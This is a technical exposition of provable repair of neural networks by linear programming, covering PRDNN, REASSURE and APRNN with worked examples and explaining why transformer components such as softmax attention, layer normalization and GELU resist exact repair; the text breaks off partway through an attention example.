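# Why softmax attention, layer normalization and GELU resist linear-programming repair of neural networks

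## The repair problem and the parts of a transformer

Provable repair means changing the parameters of a trained neural network so that a stated requirement is guaranteed to hold. The parameters, called weights and biases, are the numbers the network uses to compute its output from its input, and training sets them from examples. Training tends to produce good behaviour on average, but it does not guarantee good behaviour on any particular input. An image classifier can mislabel a photograph that any person would label correctly, and a collision-avoidance network can, for some positions of the other aircraft, advise a turn towards it.

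Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) introduced the repair problem in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* to address such failures. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which continues training on the inputs the network got wrong. It offers no formal guarantee and can reduce accuracy on inputs the network previously handled correctly, a loss Sotoudeh and Thakur call drawdown.

Exact repair methods turn the task into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. When a requirement covers a whole region of inputs, these methods need a network made of linear pieces. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, are not made of linear pieces because they use softmax attention, layer normalization and the GELU activation function.

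### The problem as a formula

Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, write the problem in one line. Given a network $N$ with parameters $\theta$, a set of inputs $P$ and a set of permitted outputs $Q$, find new parameters $\theta'$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta'} \|\theta' - \theta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \forall x \in P:\ N(x;\theta') \in Q.$$

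Both $P$ and $Q$ are polytopes, which are sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities. For example, suppose a classifier should keep its label when an image changes slightly. Then $P$ is the box of all images whose pixels each lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and $Q$ is the set of all output vectors in which the correct label has the highest score. With ten labels, $Q$ needs nine inequalities.

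Repair minimises the size of the parameter change as a proxy for what the user wants, which is for the network to behave as before everywhere else. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) instead calls for decision boundaries as similar as possible to the old ones. Measures such as the sum of the absolute parameter changes or the largest single change suit linear programming because linear inequalities can express both.

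The symbol $\forall$ ("for all") makes repair difficult because a box contains infinitely many inputs, and each adds a constraint on $\theta'$. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) therefore treats repair as a case of robust optimisation, the study of problems with infinitely many constraints. A network repaired only on a finite sample of inputs may still fail on others. One can search for such a failure, add it to the sample, solve again, and repeat until the search proves that no failures remain. Boetius and colleagues proved that this loop ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and a single neuron with the ReLU activation, $\max(0,z)$. They also showed that it can run forever on ReLU networks when the input set is unbounded. They could not determine whether it always ends for a whole network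 with a bounded input set, the case that matters most in practice.

Point repair avoids the difficulty because its requirement covers only a finite list of inputs, so "for all" reduces to a list of conditions. Region repair covers every input in a continuous set. Sotoudeh and Thakur give an example with handwritten digits, in which a straight line connects a clean image to the same image under heavy fog, and every image between them shows an intermediate amount of fog. Point repair can guarantee that the network classifies the two ends correctly, or any hundred images along the line, while region repair extends the guarantee to every image on it.

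Repair also differs from verification, which keeps the parameters fixed and checks whether the network already meets the requirement. Verification is the older and better-developed field, with an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs, and a time limit. A tool may prove the property, produce a counterexample, or give up. For ReLU networks, verification is co-NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time on the worst instances. Repair includes verification as a sub-problem, because each candidate $\theta'$ has to be checked, and adds a search over the parameters.

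How much difficulty the search adds is not fully known. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), a recent preprint, gives an upper bound by placing a version of repair with continuous weights in a class of problems of the form "do real numbers exist such that, for all other real numbers, certain polynomial conditions hold?". Wurm conjectures that repair is as hard as any problem in the class.

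### Linear programs

A linear program minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. For example, suppose the model $y = wx + b$ has $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, and its output must be at least 2 at $x = 1$ and at most 3 at $x = 3$. Its current outputs at those points are 1 and 3, so it violates the first condition. Adding 1 to the bias $b$ would fix that but violate the second condition.

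Let $u$ be the amount by which the repair lowers the weight and $v$ the amount by which it raises the bias. The new output is $(1-u)x + v$, and the smallest repair solves

$$\min\ u + v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v - u \ge 1,\quad v - 3u \le 0,\quad u, v \ge 0.$$

The two conditions on the output rule out changes of the opposite sign, so the last two inequalities exclude no valid repair. On a graph with $u$ and $v$ as axes, each inequality is satisfied on one side of a straight line. The pairs that satisfy all of them form a wedge, and the objective is smallest at its tip, $u = 1/2$, $v = 3/2$. The repaired model is $y = x/2 + 3/2$, which gives exactly 2 and 3.

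Real repair problems of this kind have the same form, with one unknown for each weight in the layer being repaired. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time. If the inequalities contradict one another, the solver shows that no repair of the chosen kind exists.

The inputs 1 and 3 enter this program only as constant coefficients, and $u$ and $v$ are the only unknowns. The program also solves a region repair in which the output must lie between 2 and 3 for every $x$ from 1 to 3. The graph of the model is a straight line, so it stays within these bounds over the whole interval if it meets them at $x = 1$ and $x = 3$, which the solution above does.

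### Sound, complete and conservative

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions for verifiers. A verifier is sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every property that is true. Similarly, a repair method is sound if it returns only networks that meet the requirement, and complete if it finds a repair whenever one exists. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) presents theorems stating that its method, REASSURE, is sound and complete. REASSURE attaches a small patch network to a faulty part of the input space. According to Tao and Thakur, later work showed that it is neither sound nor complete.

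Many sound methods give up completeness for speed. They compute a set that contains every possible output, usually along with some the network cannot produce, and check whether the whole set meets the requirement. If it does, so does the network, but if it does not, the check is inconclusive because the network may never produce the output that violates the requirement. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes this outcome as a false alarm.

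Such a method is conservative. For example, if $x$ is between 0 and 1, the expression $x - x$ is always 0, but a method that bounds the two occurrences of $x$ separately can only show that the value lies between −1 and 1. It therefore cannot prove that the value stays below 0.5. In verification the result is then "unknown", which earns no points under the competition rules, while a correct answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 150. The consequences are worse in repair, where a conservative method may alter weights that needed no change or fail to find an easy repair.

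Soundness here assumes exact real arithmetic. Computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ can come out as 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-number formula and still wrong about the network as it runs on a particular machine. The same problem presumably affects any repair proved correct only for the formula.

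### One transformer block

A transformer represents a text as a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and passes them through a stack of similar blocks. The formulas below follow the layout of BERT, a 2018 language model that several repair papers use as a test case. They show one attention head, but real models run several in parallel and combine the results.

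The block first multiplies each vector by three weight matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

It then scores how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$ by taking the inner product of a query and a key and dividing by the square root of their length $d_k$. The softmax function turns the scores for token $i$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

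$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

Two scores of 0 and $\ln 3$, for instance, become weights of 1/4 and 3/4. The output of attention for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by a further matrix. A residual connection adds the original vector back:

$$a_i = W_O \sum_j p_{ij} v_j, \qquad r_i = x_i + a_i.$$

Next comes layer normalization, which rescales each vector by its own statistics. For a vector $r$ with $d$ entries,

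$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries, $\sigma^2$ is their variance, $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters. The constant $\epsilon$, about $10^{-5}$ in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), prevents division by zero. Leaving $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ aside, the vector $(1, 3)$ has mean 2 and variance 1 and becomes $(-1, 1)$. So does $(2, 6)$: doubling every entry makes no difference.

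The second half of the block is a feed-forward network with two layers, which acts on each token separately. Writing $h_i = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(r_i)$,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. GELU resembles ReLU with the corner rounded off. Large positive numbers pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones come out near zero, but GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(−1) about −0.16. Another residual addition and another normalization give the block's output, $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_i + \mathrm{FFN}(h_i))$. In a classifier such as BERT, a final linear layer after the last block turns one of the resulting vectors into a score for each label.

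Many recent language models differ from this in ways that matter for repair. They usually normalize the input to each half of the block instead of the sum that comes out, the arrangement that *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) writes out in full. Most also replace layer normalization with RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

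*Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families among the models that have made this change, while the classical transformers for images keep layer normalization. The feed-forward part has changed as well. As *ViT-5* (2026) notes, language models have widely moved from GELU to a gated form called SwiGLU, which uses three matrices:

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

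SiLU is a smooth curve much like GELU. The gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which the older feed-forward part never does.

### Nonlinear in the inputs, in the weights, or in both

Calling a transformer nonlinear is ambiguous, because a network can be linear in its parameters but not in its input, or the reverse. The one-line model above was linear in its parameters at each input, so every condition was a linear inequality. It was also linear in its input, so checking the two endpoints of an interval was enough to cover the whole interval.

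Consider $y = wx^2$. At any given input, the output is a constant times $w$, so point repair is a linear program, but region repair fails. Suppose the output must be at least 0.5 for every $x$ from −1 to 1. With $w = 1$, the output is 1 at both ends but 0 in the middle, so checking only the ends misses the violation. The same problem arises when only the last linear layer of a transformer is edited, because the scores are linear in that layer's weights however complicated the earlier blocks are. Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact method also relies on linearity in the edited weights. It can repair regions only for networks that are piecewise linear in their inputs, where checking finitely many points is enough.

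The network $y = w_1 w_2 x$ has two layers with no activation function between them. With constant weights, $y$ is linear in $x$, so its values at the endpoints of an interval bound its values inside. But if the repair may change both weights, even a condition on the output at the single input $x = 1$ involves the product $w_1 w_2$, and no linear inequality in the weights expresses it. Wurm's sharpest result concerns networks of this type, which have no activation functions. With constant weights, verifying them is a linear program. If the weights may vary, even within very narrow ranges, deciding whether some choice of weights and input leads to a forbidden output becomes as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The proof needs some weights to appear in two places in the network.

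Smooth activations can cause the same problem even when only one layer is repaired. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits the layer just before a transformer's final classifier and keeps the earlier layers fixed. An activation function still comes between the edited layer and the scores, so the margin between the right label and its strongest rival is nonlinear in the edited weights, even at a single known input. Point repair is then no longer an exact linear program, and region repair must also handle nonlinearity in the inputs. In a full transformer block, any edit to the matrices that feed the last normalization makes the repair problem nonlinear in both the weights and the inputs.

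## How linear programming gives exact repair of piecewise-linear networks

The last layer is the easiest to repair exactly. If the earlier layers stay fixed, each input $x$ reaches the last layer as a constant vector $h(x)$. A linear last layer with weights $W$ and bias $c$ then outputs $(W+\Delta)h(x) + c$, where $\Delta$ is the change made by the repair, so any linear condition on the output is a linear inequality in $\Delta$. Sotoudeh and Thakur credit this case to *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* by Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), who looked for the smallest change to a trained network that removes a fault.

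Earlier layers are harder to repair because activation functions come between them and the output. Goldberger and colleagues repaired them by turning repair into a verification problem, which takes exponential time in the worst case. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, that method repaired an aircraft collision-avoidance network on only three inputs in a few days. Their own tool, PRDNN, used linear programming to repair the same network on two-dimensional regions of its input space in under thirty seconds.

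### Why one weight has two effects

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the difficulty with a network that has one input and three hidden ReLU neurons. The first neuron is inactive for positive inputs, where the network computes

$$y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

The graph falls from 0 to −1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at −1. The corner at $x = 1$, where the last neuron switches on, separates two linear regions.

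Suppose a repair raises the weight on $x$ in the last neuron from 1 to 2, so the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$. The slope to the right of the corner changes from 0 to 1, and the corner moves from 1 to 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this double effect "coupling".

Coupling makes the output nonlinear in the weight even at a single input. At $x = 0.75$, the output for weight $w$ is $-0.75 + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75w - 1)$, which stays at −0.75 until $w$ passes 4/3 and then rises. In a larger network, a repair algorithm has to determine whether each neuron should be active on each input after the repair. The number of combinations grows exponentially, and repairing even one layer is NP-hard.

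### The decoupled network

PRDNN separates the two effects by running two copies of the network. One copy, the activation channel, keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are active. The other, the value channel, computes the output, and the repair changes only its weights.

Write $W^a_i$ and $W^v_i$ for the weights of layer $i$ in the two channels, $\sigma$ for the activation function, and $a_i$ and $v_i$ for the two channels' outputs at that layer. Both channels start from the input, so $a_0 = v_0 = x$. The activation channel works as usual:

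$$z_i = W^a_i a_{i-1}, \qquad a_i = \sigma(z_i).$$

The value channel replaces $\sigma$ by its tangent at $z_i$:

$$v_i = L_i(W^v_i v_{i-1}), \qquad L_i(u) = \sigma(z_i) + D\sigma(z_i)\,(u - z_i),$$

where $D\sigma(z_i)$ is the derivative of $\sigma$ at $z_i$, or the matrix of its partial derivatives if $\sigma$ acts on a vector. For ReLU, the tangent is the function $u$ if the activation channel's neuron is active, and 0 if it is not. A value neuron whose counterpart is active therefore passes on −1 as −1, where an ordinary ReLU would output 0.

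Before the repair, the two channels have the same weights. A tangent has the same value as its function at the point where they touch, so the decoupled network computes exactly the same outputs as the original.

Now let the repair add $\Delta$ to the value weights of one layer $j$. The activation channel does not change, so for a given input $x$ every tangent $L_i$ stays the same. Nothing changes before layer $j$. At layer $j$, the tangent receives $(W^v_j + \Delta)v_{j-1}$, which is linear in $\Delta$, and every later step applies an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) that does not depend on $\Delta$. A chain of affine functions is affine, so

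$$N'(x;\Delta) = N(x) + J_x \Delta,$$

where $J_x$ contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight in the layer. In an ordinary network this formula is only a first-order approximation. In the decoupled network it holds exactly for changes of any size.

If the requirement at $x$ is $A\,N'(x) \le b$, substituting the formula gives

$$A J_x \Delta \le b - A\,N(x).$$

The only unknowns are the entries of $\Delta$. Minimising the size of $\Delta$ subject to these inequalities for every input in the requirement gives a linear program. If it has no solution, no change to that layer's value weights can meet the requirement.

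### The running example

In the example network, the output is −0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and −1 at $x = 1.5$. Suppose that it should lie between −1 and −0.8 at the first input and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. The repair may change the weights from $x$ to the three hidden neurons by $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$, and the bias of the third by $\Delta_4$. The first neuron is inactive at both inputs, so $\Delta_1$ has no effect. The first output has to fall by between 0.3 and 0.5, and the second has to rise by between 0.8 and 1. The linear program is therefore

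$$\min\ |\Delta_1| + |\Delta_2| + |\Delta_3| + |\Delta_4|$$

subject to

$$0.3 \le 0.5\Delta_2 \le 0.5,$$

$$0.8 \le 1.5(\Delta_3 - \Delta_2) + \Delta_4 \le 1.$$

The first condition puts $\Delta_2$ between 0.6 and 1, and the smallest choice is 0.6. This also lowers the output at $x = 1.5$ from −1 to −1.9, so $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$ together must raise it by 1.7 to reach −0.2. One unit of $\Delta_3$ raises it by 1.5 and one unit of $\Delta_4$ by only 1, so the smallest repair uses $\Delta_3 = 1.7/1.5 \approx 1.13$ and leaves $\Delta_4$ at 0. The repaired outputs are −0.8 and −0.2.

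These changes work only in the decoupled network. If one copies the new weights into the ordinary network, the third neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2.13x - 1)$ and switches on at about $x = 0.47$ instead of $x = 1$. At $x = 0.5$ it adds about 0.07 to the output, which becomes −0.73 and breaks the first condition. In the decoupled network the neuron still switches on at $x = 1$, but the output, which was continuous in the original network, jumps there from −1.6 to about −0.47.

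Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, on 752 photographs, of which it had classified 18.6% correctly. They ran the linear program separately for each of ten layers. It found a repair in seven layers, proved that none exists in two, and ran out of time on one. Every repaired network classified all 752 photographs correctly, but drawdown ranged from 5.3 to 58.8 percentage points and tended to be lower for later layers. Fine-tuning until the network classified every photograph correctly produced drawdown of 13.4 points with one group of settings and 15.4 with another. Each repair was the smallest possible for its layer, so a small change in the weights evidently does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

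### Point repair works for any activation function

The argument so far requires only a straight-line function that agrees with $\sigma$ at the right point and does not depend on $\Delta$, so it also applies to networks that are not piecewise linear. Every differentiable activation function has such a line, its tangent at that point, so PRDNN's point repair is exact for tanh, sigmoid and GELU as well as for ReLU. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that the activation function need not even be differentiable, because any line through the right point can replace the tangent.

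The function $\sigma$ may also act on a whole vector, so in principle the argument extends to softmax and layer normalization if we treat everything between two layers of weights as a single function. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not test the method on a transformer. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) report in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that the PRDNN implementation supports only piecewise-linear activation functions, although the theory is more general.

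The guarantee applies only to the decoupled network. Take a single neuron $y = \tanh(wx)$ with $w = 1$, and suppose its output at $x = 1$ should be at least 0.9. The current output is about 0.76 and the slope of the tangent is about 0.42, so the linear program raises the value weight by 0.33. The decoupled neuron then outputs exactly 0.9, but an ordinary tanh neuron with weight 1.33 outputs only 0.87. If the output had to be at least 1.2, the linear program would still find a repair, even though no tanh neuron can output more than 1.

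For the same reason, methods such as WARP, which write a linearized change back into an ordinary network, need a separate check. Sotoudeh and Thakur do not convert the decoupled network back into a standard one, leaving that to future work. Running the decoupled network takes a modest amount of extra computation. In a test by Tao and colleagues, a small digit classifier took 0.35 seconds to process 10,000 images after decoupling, compared with 0.2 seconds before.

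### From points to regions

Region repair is the step for which PRDNN needs linear pieces. Within one linear region of the original network, the same neurons are active at every input, so every input has the same tangents $L_i$. The value channel is then a chain of fixed affine functions, which makes it affine in $x$. Because the repair does not change the activation channel, the edited network is affine on the same regions as the original. PRDNN can therefore list these regions before it solves the linear program, and the list remains correct whatever the solution is.

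With a smooth activation function, the tangent changes from one input to the next. The edited network is still linear in $\Delta$ at each input, but it is generally not affine in $x$ on any region.

Once the network is affine on a polytope $R$, checking the vertices is enough. Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the vertices of $R$. Every point $x$ in $R$ is a weighted average of them,

$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i r_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

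An affine function preserves weighted averages, so $N'(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i N'(r_i)$. If $A\,N'(r_i) \le b$ at every vertex, then

$$A\,N'(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, A\,N'(r_i) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\, b = b.$$

The requirement thus holds everywhere in $R$. The vertices belong to $R$, so testing them adds no condition beyond the original requirement. Repairing the network over a region therefore reduces to repairing it at a finite list of vertices, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points.

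Suppose, for instance, that the output of the example network should lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. The corner at $x = 1$ splits this interval into two pieces with two endpoints each, so there are four key points. The point $x = 1$ appears twice because the repaired network may jump there, and both pieces have to satisfy the requirement. The current outputs at the key points are −0.5, −1, −1 and −1. The first may fall by at most 0.3 or rise by at most 0.1, and each of the others has to rise by between 0.2 and 0.6:

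$$-0.1 \le 0.5\Delta_2 \le 0.3,$$

$$0.2 \le -\Delta_2 \le 0.6,$$

$$0.2 \le \Delta_3 + \Delta_4 - \Delta_2 \le 0.6,$$

$$0.2 \le 1.5(\Delta_3 - \Delta_2) + \Delta_4 \le 0.6.$$

The first condition requires $\Delta_2 \ge -0.2$ and the second requires $\Delta_2 \le -0.2$, so $\Delta_2$ must equal −0.2. The other two conditions then hold with no further changes. The smallest repair therefore changes one weight, and the outputs at the key points are −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7. (Sotoudeh and Thakur's printed version omits $\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$ from the third condition, which does not affect the answer.)

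Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to 100 lines between clean and foggy digits, which produced 16,024 key points. Repairing the last layer of a small classifier took 18 seconds and guaranteed the correct label at every point on the lines. Accuracy on other foggy digits rose from 19.5% to 65.5%, while accuracy on clean digits fell by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning with one group of settings did better on both measures, gaining 60 points on the other foggy digits and losing 3.2 on clean ones, but with another group it lost 31.4 points on clean digits. Fine-tuning also gave no guarantee for the points between its samples.

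Listing the linear regions is the main obstacle to covering larger input sets. Their number can grow exponentially, and theoretical results suggest about $m^n$ of them for an $n$-dimensional polytope and a network with $m$ neurons. The software that PRDNN uses can handle lines in large networks and planes in medium-sized ones.

Sotoudeh and Thakur wanted the collision-avoidance network to meet a safety requirement over a five-dimensional set of inputs, but they repaired it only on ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices of that set. The requirement allowed either of two advisories, and a linear program cannot express "or", so at each key point they required whichever of the two had scored higher before the repair. The linear program had a solution only for the last layer. The repaired network meets the requirement everywhere on the ten slices, but the guarantee does not cover the rest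 of the set, where the repair corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known violations and left 290.

### Patching one linear region at a time

Fu and Li's *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* introduces REASSURE, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a patch network for each linear region with a wrong output. The patch computes an affine correction that makes the output meet the requirement on that region. A support network makes the correction fade to zero outside the region, so the output remains continuous.

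Fu and Li state that, if the correction fades quickly enough, a patch does not make any correct region incorrect and leaves the output unchanged on regions that do not touch the patched one. They also state that patching a new region does not undo an earlier repair.

Tao and colleagues, who developed a competing tool, dispute that the method is sound. They describe three situations in which REASSURE returns a network that violates the requirement:

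- Two inputs in the same linear region have conflicting requirements. No single affine correction can satisfy both, and the tool does not detect the conflict.
- One linear region overlaps two input polytopes with different requirements. REASSURE adds a patch for each, and the sum of two corrections need not satisfy either requirement.
- Two neighbouring linear regions have different requirements. On their shared boundary, the support networks can make the output violate both.

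The disagreement may be partly about scope, because Fu and Li state their theorem on side effects for a single correctness property, while each of these cases involves at least two requirements. The theorem could be true as stated and still not cover cases that a user would expect it to. But the third case is hard to reconcile with the claim that a new patch never undoes an old one.

REASSURE also has practical limitations. In tests by Tao and colleagues, it corrected 100 foggy digits with no drawdown but did not improve accuracy on other foggy digits. The patches make the network much larger. Correcting 500 linear regions increased one digit classifier from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million, and the repaired network took a minute to classify a single image.

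### Keeping the original architecture

Tao and colleagues designed their tool, APRNN, to return an ordinary network with the same layers and activation functions as the original. Changing a weight in such a network can switch neurons on or off, so APRNN adds conditions to the linear program that prevent unwanted switching.

APRNN takes an input polytope as a list of vertices. It chooses a reference point, records which neurons are active there, and requires the same neurons to be active at every vertex in the repaired network. If a ReLU neuron is active at the reference point, its input $z$ must satisfy $z \ge 0$ at every vertex, and its output is $z$. If it is inactive, $z$ must satisfy $z < 0$, and its output is 0. The output is linear in $z$ in both cases. Each linear program changes the weights of only one layer so that $z$ is also linear in the unknowns. It can also change the biases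 from that layer onwards, because they are added and never multiplied by another unknown.

One of their examples is the network

$$y = 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x) - 0.5.$$

Suppose that the output should lie between −0.1 and 0.1 for every $x$ from −1.5 to −0.5. It is currently 0.25 at one end and −0.25 at the other, and only the first neuron is active at either. Let $w$ and $b$ be this neuron's weight and bias, and let $c$ be the bias of the output. The linear program contains

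$$-1.5w + b \ge 0, \qquad -0.5w + b \ge 0,$$

$$-0.1 \le -0.75w + 0.5b + c \le 0.1,$$

$$-0.1 \le -0.25w + 0.5b + c \le 0.1,$$

together with conditions that keep the other two neurons inactive. Changing $w$ from −1 to −0.4 and $c$ from −0.5 to −0.2 gives outputs of 0.1 and −0.1 at the two ends. The same neuron is active throughout the interval, so the output runs in a straight line between these values.

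An interval that contains a corner needs an extra step. Suppose the output should also lie between 0 and 0.4 for every $x$ from 1.5 to 3. The second neuron switches on at $x = 2$, which puts a corner inside this interval. When Tao and colleagues repaired only the ends, the outputs there were 0.35 and 0.4, but the output at $x = 2$ was about 0.53. APRNN therefore first solves a linear program that moves the corner from 2 to 3, so that the whole interval lies in one linear region. It then changes the second layer to bring the output into range.

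Every solution of APRNN's linear programs meets the requirement, so the method is sound, but it is not complete because the programs exclude repairs with a different activation pattern. A user can sometimes recover such repairs by choosing other reference points. Tao and colleagues give a case with three inputs, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, that lie in one linear region. Their outputs should be at most 0.4, at least 0.5 and at most 0.5, respectively. On a straight line, the middle output is the average of the outer two, so it cannot exceed 0.45. PRDNN keeps the linear regions fixed, so it finds no repair. APRNN finds one when it uses a reference point from another linear region for the first input, which puts a corner between the inputs.

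Because APRNN does not list linear regions, it can cover sets of inputs that PRDNN cannot. Tao and colleagues divided the entire valid input space of the collision-avoidance network into 27,600 simplices, the five-dimensional equivalents of triangles. The repair took 102 seconds and guarantees that the network satisfies all five applicable safety properties for every valid input.

The number of vertices limits this method in higher dimensions. A simplex in five dimensions has 6 vertices and a box has 32, but the box of all small changes to a 784-pixel image of a digit has $2^{784}$. When Tao and colleagues let only some of the pixels vary, APRNN reached 16 pixels, or 65,536 vertices, in about three and a half hours. They conclude that robustness to small changes in every pixel is infeasible with this vertex representation.

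### Which activation functions APRNN supports

APRNN supports activation functions that have some linear pieces, even if other parts are curved. Tao and colleagues prove this for ReLU and for Hardswish, which equals 0 below −3, $x$ above 3, and $x(x+3)/6$ in between. APRNN avoids the curved middle by requiring each neuron's input to be either at most −3 or at least 3.

GELU has no linear piece. Tao and colleagues nevertheless report that APRNN repaired all the GELU networks in an experiment. Their paper does not show how the tool encodes GELU, and the definition behind their proofs requires an exactly linear piece. Presumably the tool treats GELU as linear far from zero, where the curve is very close to a straight line. A proof would then have to account for the error in this approximation.

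The repairs also had large side effects. Correcting 100 foggy digits caused a drawdown of 42.2 points in the GELU network and 25.3 points in a Hardswish network, compared with 1.3 points in a similar test with a ReLU network of the same size. A likely reason is that Hardswish neurons often receive inputs between −3 and 3, and the repair has to push all of them into the outer pieces. Tao and colleagues leave reducing the drawdown to future work.

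### The properties that exact repair uses

Exact repair by linear programming uses three properties of the network and the requirement:

1. The output is linear in the edited weights at each input. Both point repair and region repair need this property. A linear last layer has it already. PRDNN creates it by replacing activation functions with tangents, and APRNN creates it by fixing the activation pattern and editing the weights of one layer at a time.
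2. The input set divides into finitely many linear regions. Only region repair needs this property. PRDNN lists the regions, while APRNN changes the weights until each input polytope lies inside one. Networks with smooth activations generally have none.
3. The vertices are few enough to list. PRDNN needs the vertices of every linear region inside the input set, and APRNN needs those of the input polytope. A high-dimensional box has too many vertices even when the network is affine on all of it. Tao and Thakur's later method, PREPARED, avoids listing them by using bounds that keep the weights as unknowns.

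## Softmax attention: products of unknowns and a non-convex set of repairs

Softmax attention has no linear regions, so exact region repair does not apply to it. Its output is linear in only some of its weight matrices, which also limits exact point repair.

### Three nonlinear steps

An attention head computes its output for token $i$ in three steps:

1. It multiplies a query by a key to obtain a score. Written out in full, $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, which contains a product of two tokens and a product of two weight matrices.
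2. It applies the softmax, which involves exponentials and a division.
3. It multiplies each attention weight $p_{ij}$ by the value $v_j$ and adds the results. Both factors depend on the input.

Together, the steps give

$$a_i = W_O W_V \sum_j p_{ij}\, x_j.$$

Researchers disagree about which step makes transformers hard to verify. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, blame the softmax, because it makes every attention weight depend on all the tokens. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that the softmax is fairly well behaved and that the query-key product causes the difficulty. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also emphasises these products. All three papers keep the network's weights constant. In repair, some of those weights are unknown, and the softmax causes a further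 problem because the unknowns can end up inside its exponentials.

### Which matrices keep point repair linear

Suppose the requirement applies directly to the attention output $a_i$ for a single input. If the repair changes only the value matrix $W_V$ or only the output matrix $W_O$, the scores and attention weights stay constant. The output is then linear in the unknowns, so point repair of the attention output is an exact linear program.

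Changing both matrices makes the output depend on a product of two unknowns, $W_O W_V$. The output is linear in this product, so one could treat it as a single unknown matrix, but the solution may not split back into two matrices of the right size. In GPT-2 small, a language model that Ataei uses for tests, token vectors have 768 entries and value vectors have 64. The product is therefore a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64. A linear program cannot impose this limit, because the average of two matrices of rank 64 can have rank 128.

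The query and key matrices are harder to edit. With $W_K$ constant, the scores are linear in $W_Q$, but they then pass through the softmax. If the repair changes both matrices, the exponentials contain products of unknowns.

Many models also add a bias to the keys and values. A key bias has no effect, because it adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query and the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A value bias $b_V$ adds $W_O b_V$ to the output for every token and every input, because the attention weights sum to 1. It is therefore easy to include in a linear program, but it cannot correct one output without shifting all the others.

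The decoupled network of Sotoudeh and Thakur uses tangents, which could in principle make point repair linear in the query or key matrix too, but the result may no longer behave like attention. Two tokens with equal scores have attention weights of 0.5 each. If a repair raises one score by 3, the softmax gives weights of about 0.95 and 0.05, while its tangent at the original scores gives 1.25 and −0.25, which still sum to 1 but include a negative weight.

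### A requirement that holds at both ends and fails in between

Region repair fails even if only one token varies. An invented example shows this. A head with a constant query attends to two tokens. The first has score $-x$ and value $x$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 6, and the second has score 0 and value 0. The output is

$$\frac{x e^{-x}}{e^{-x} + 1} = \frac{x}{1+e^x}.$$

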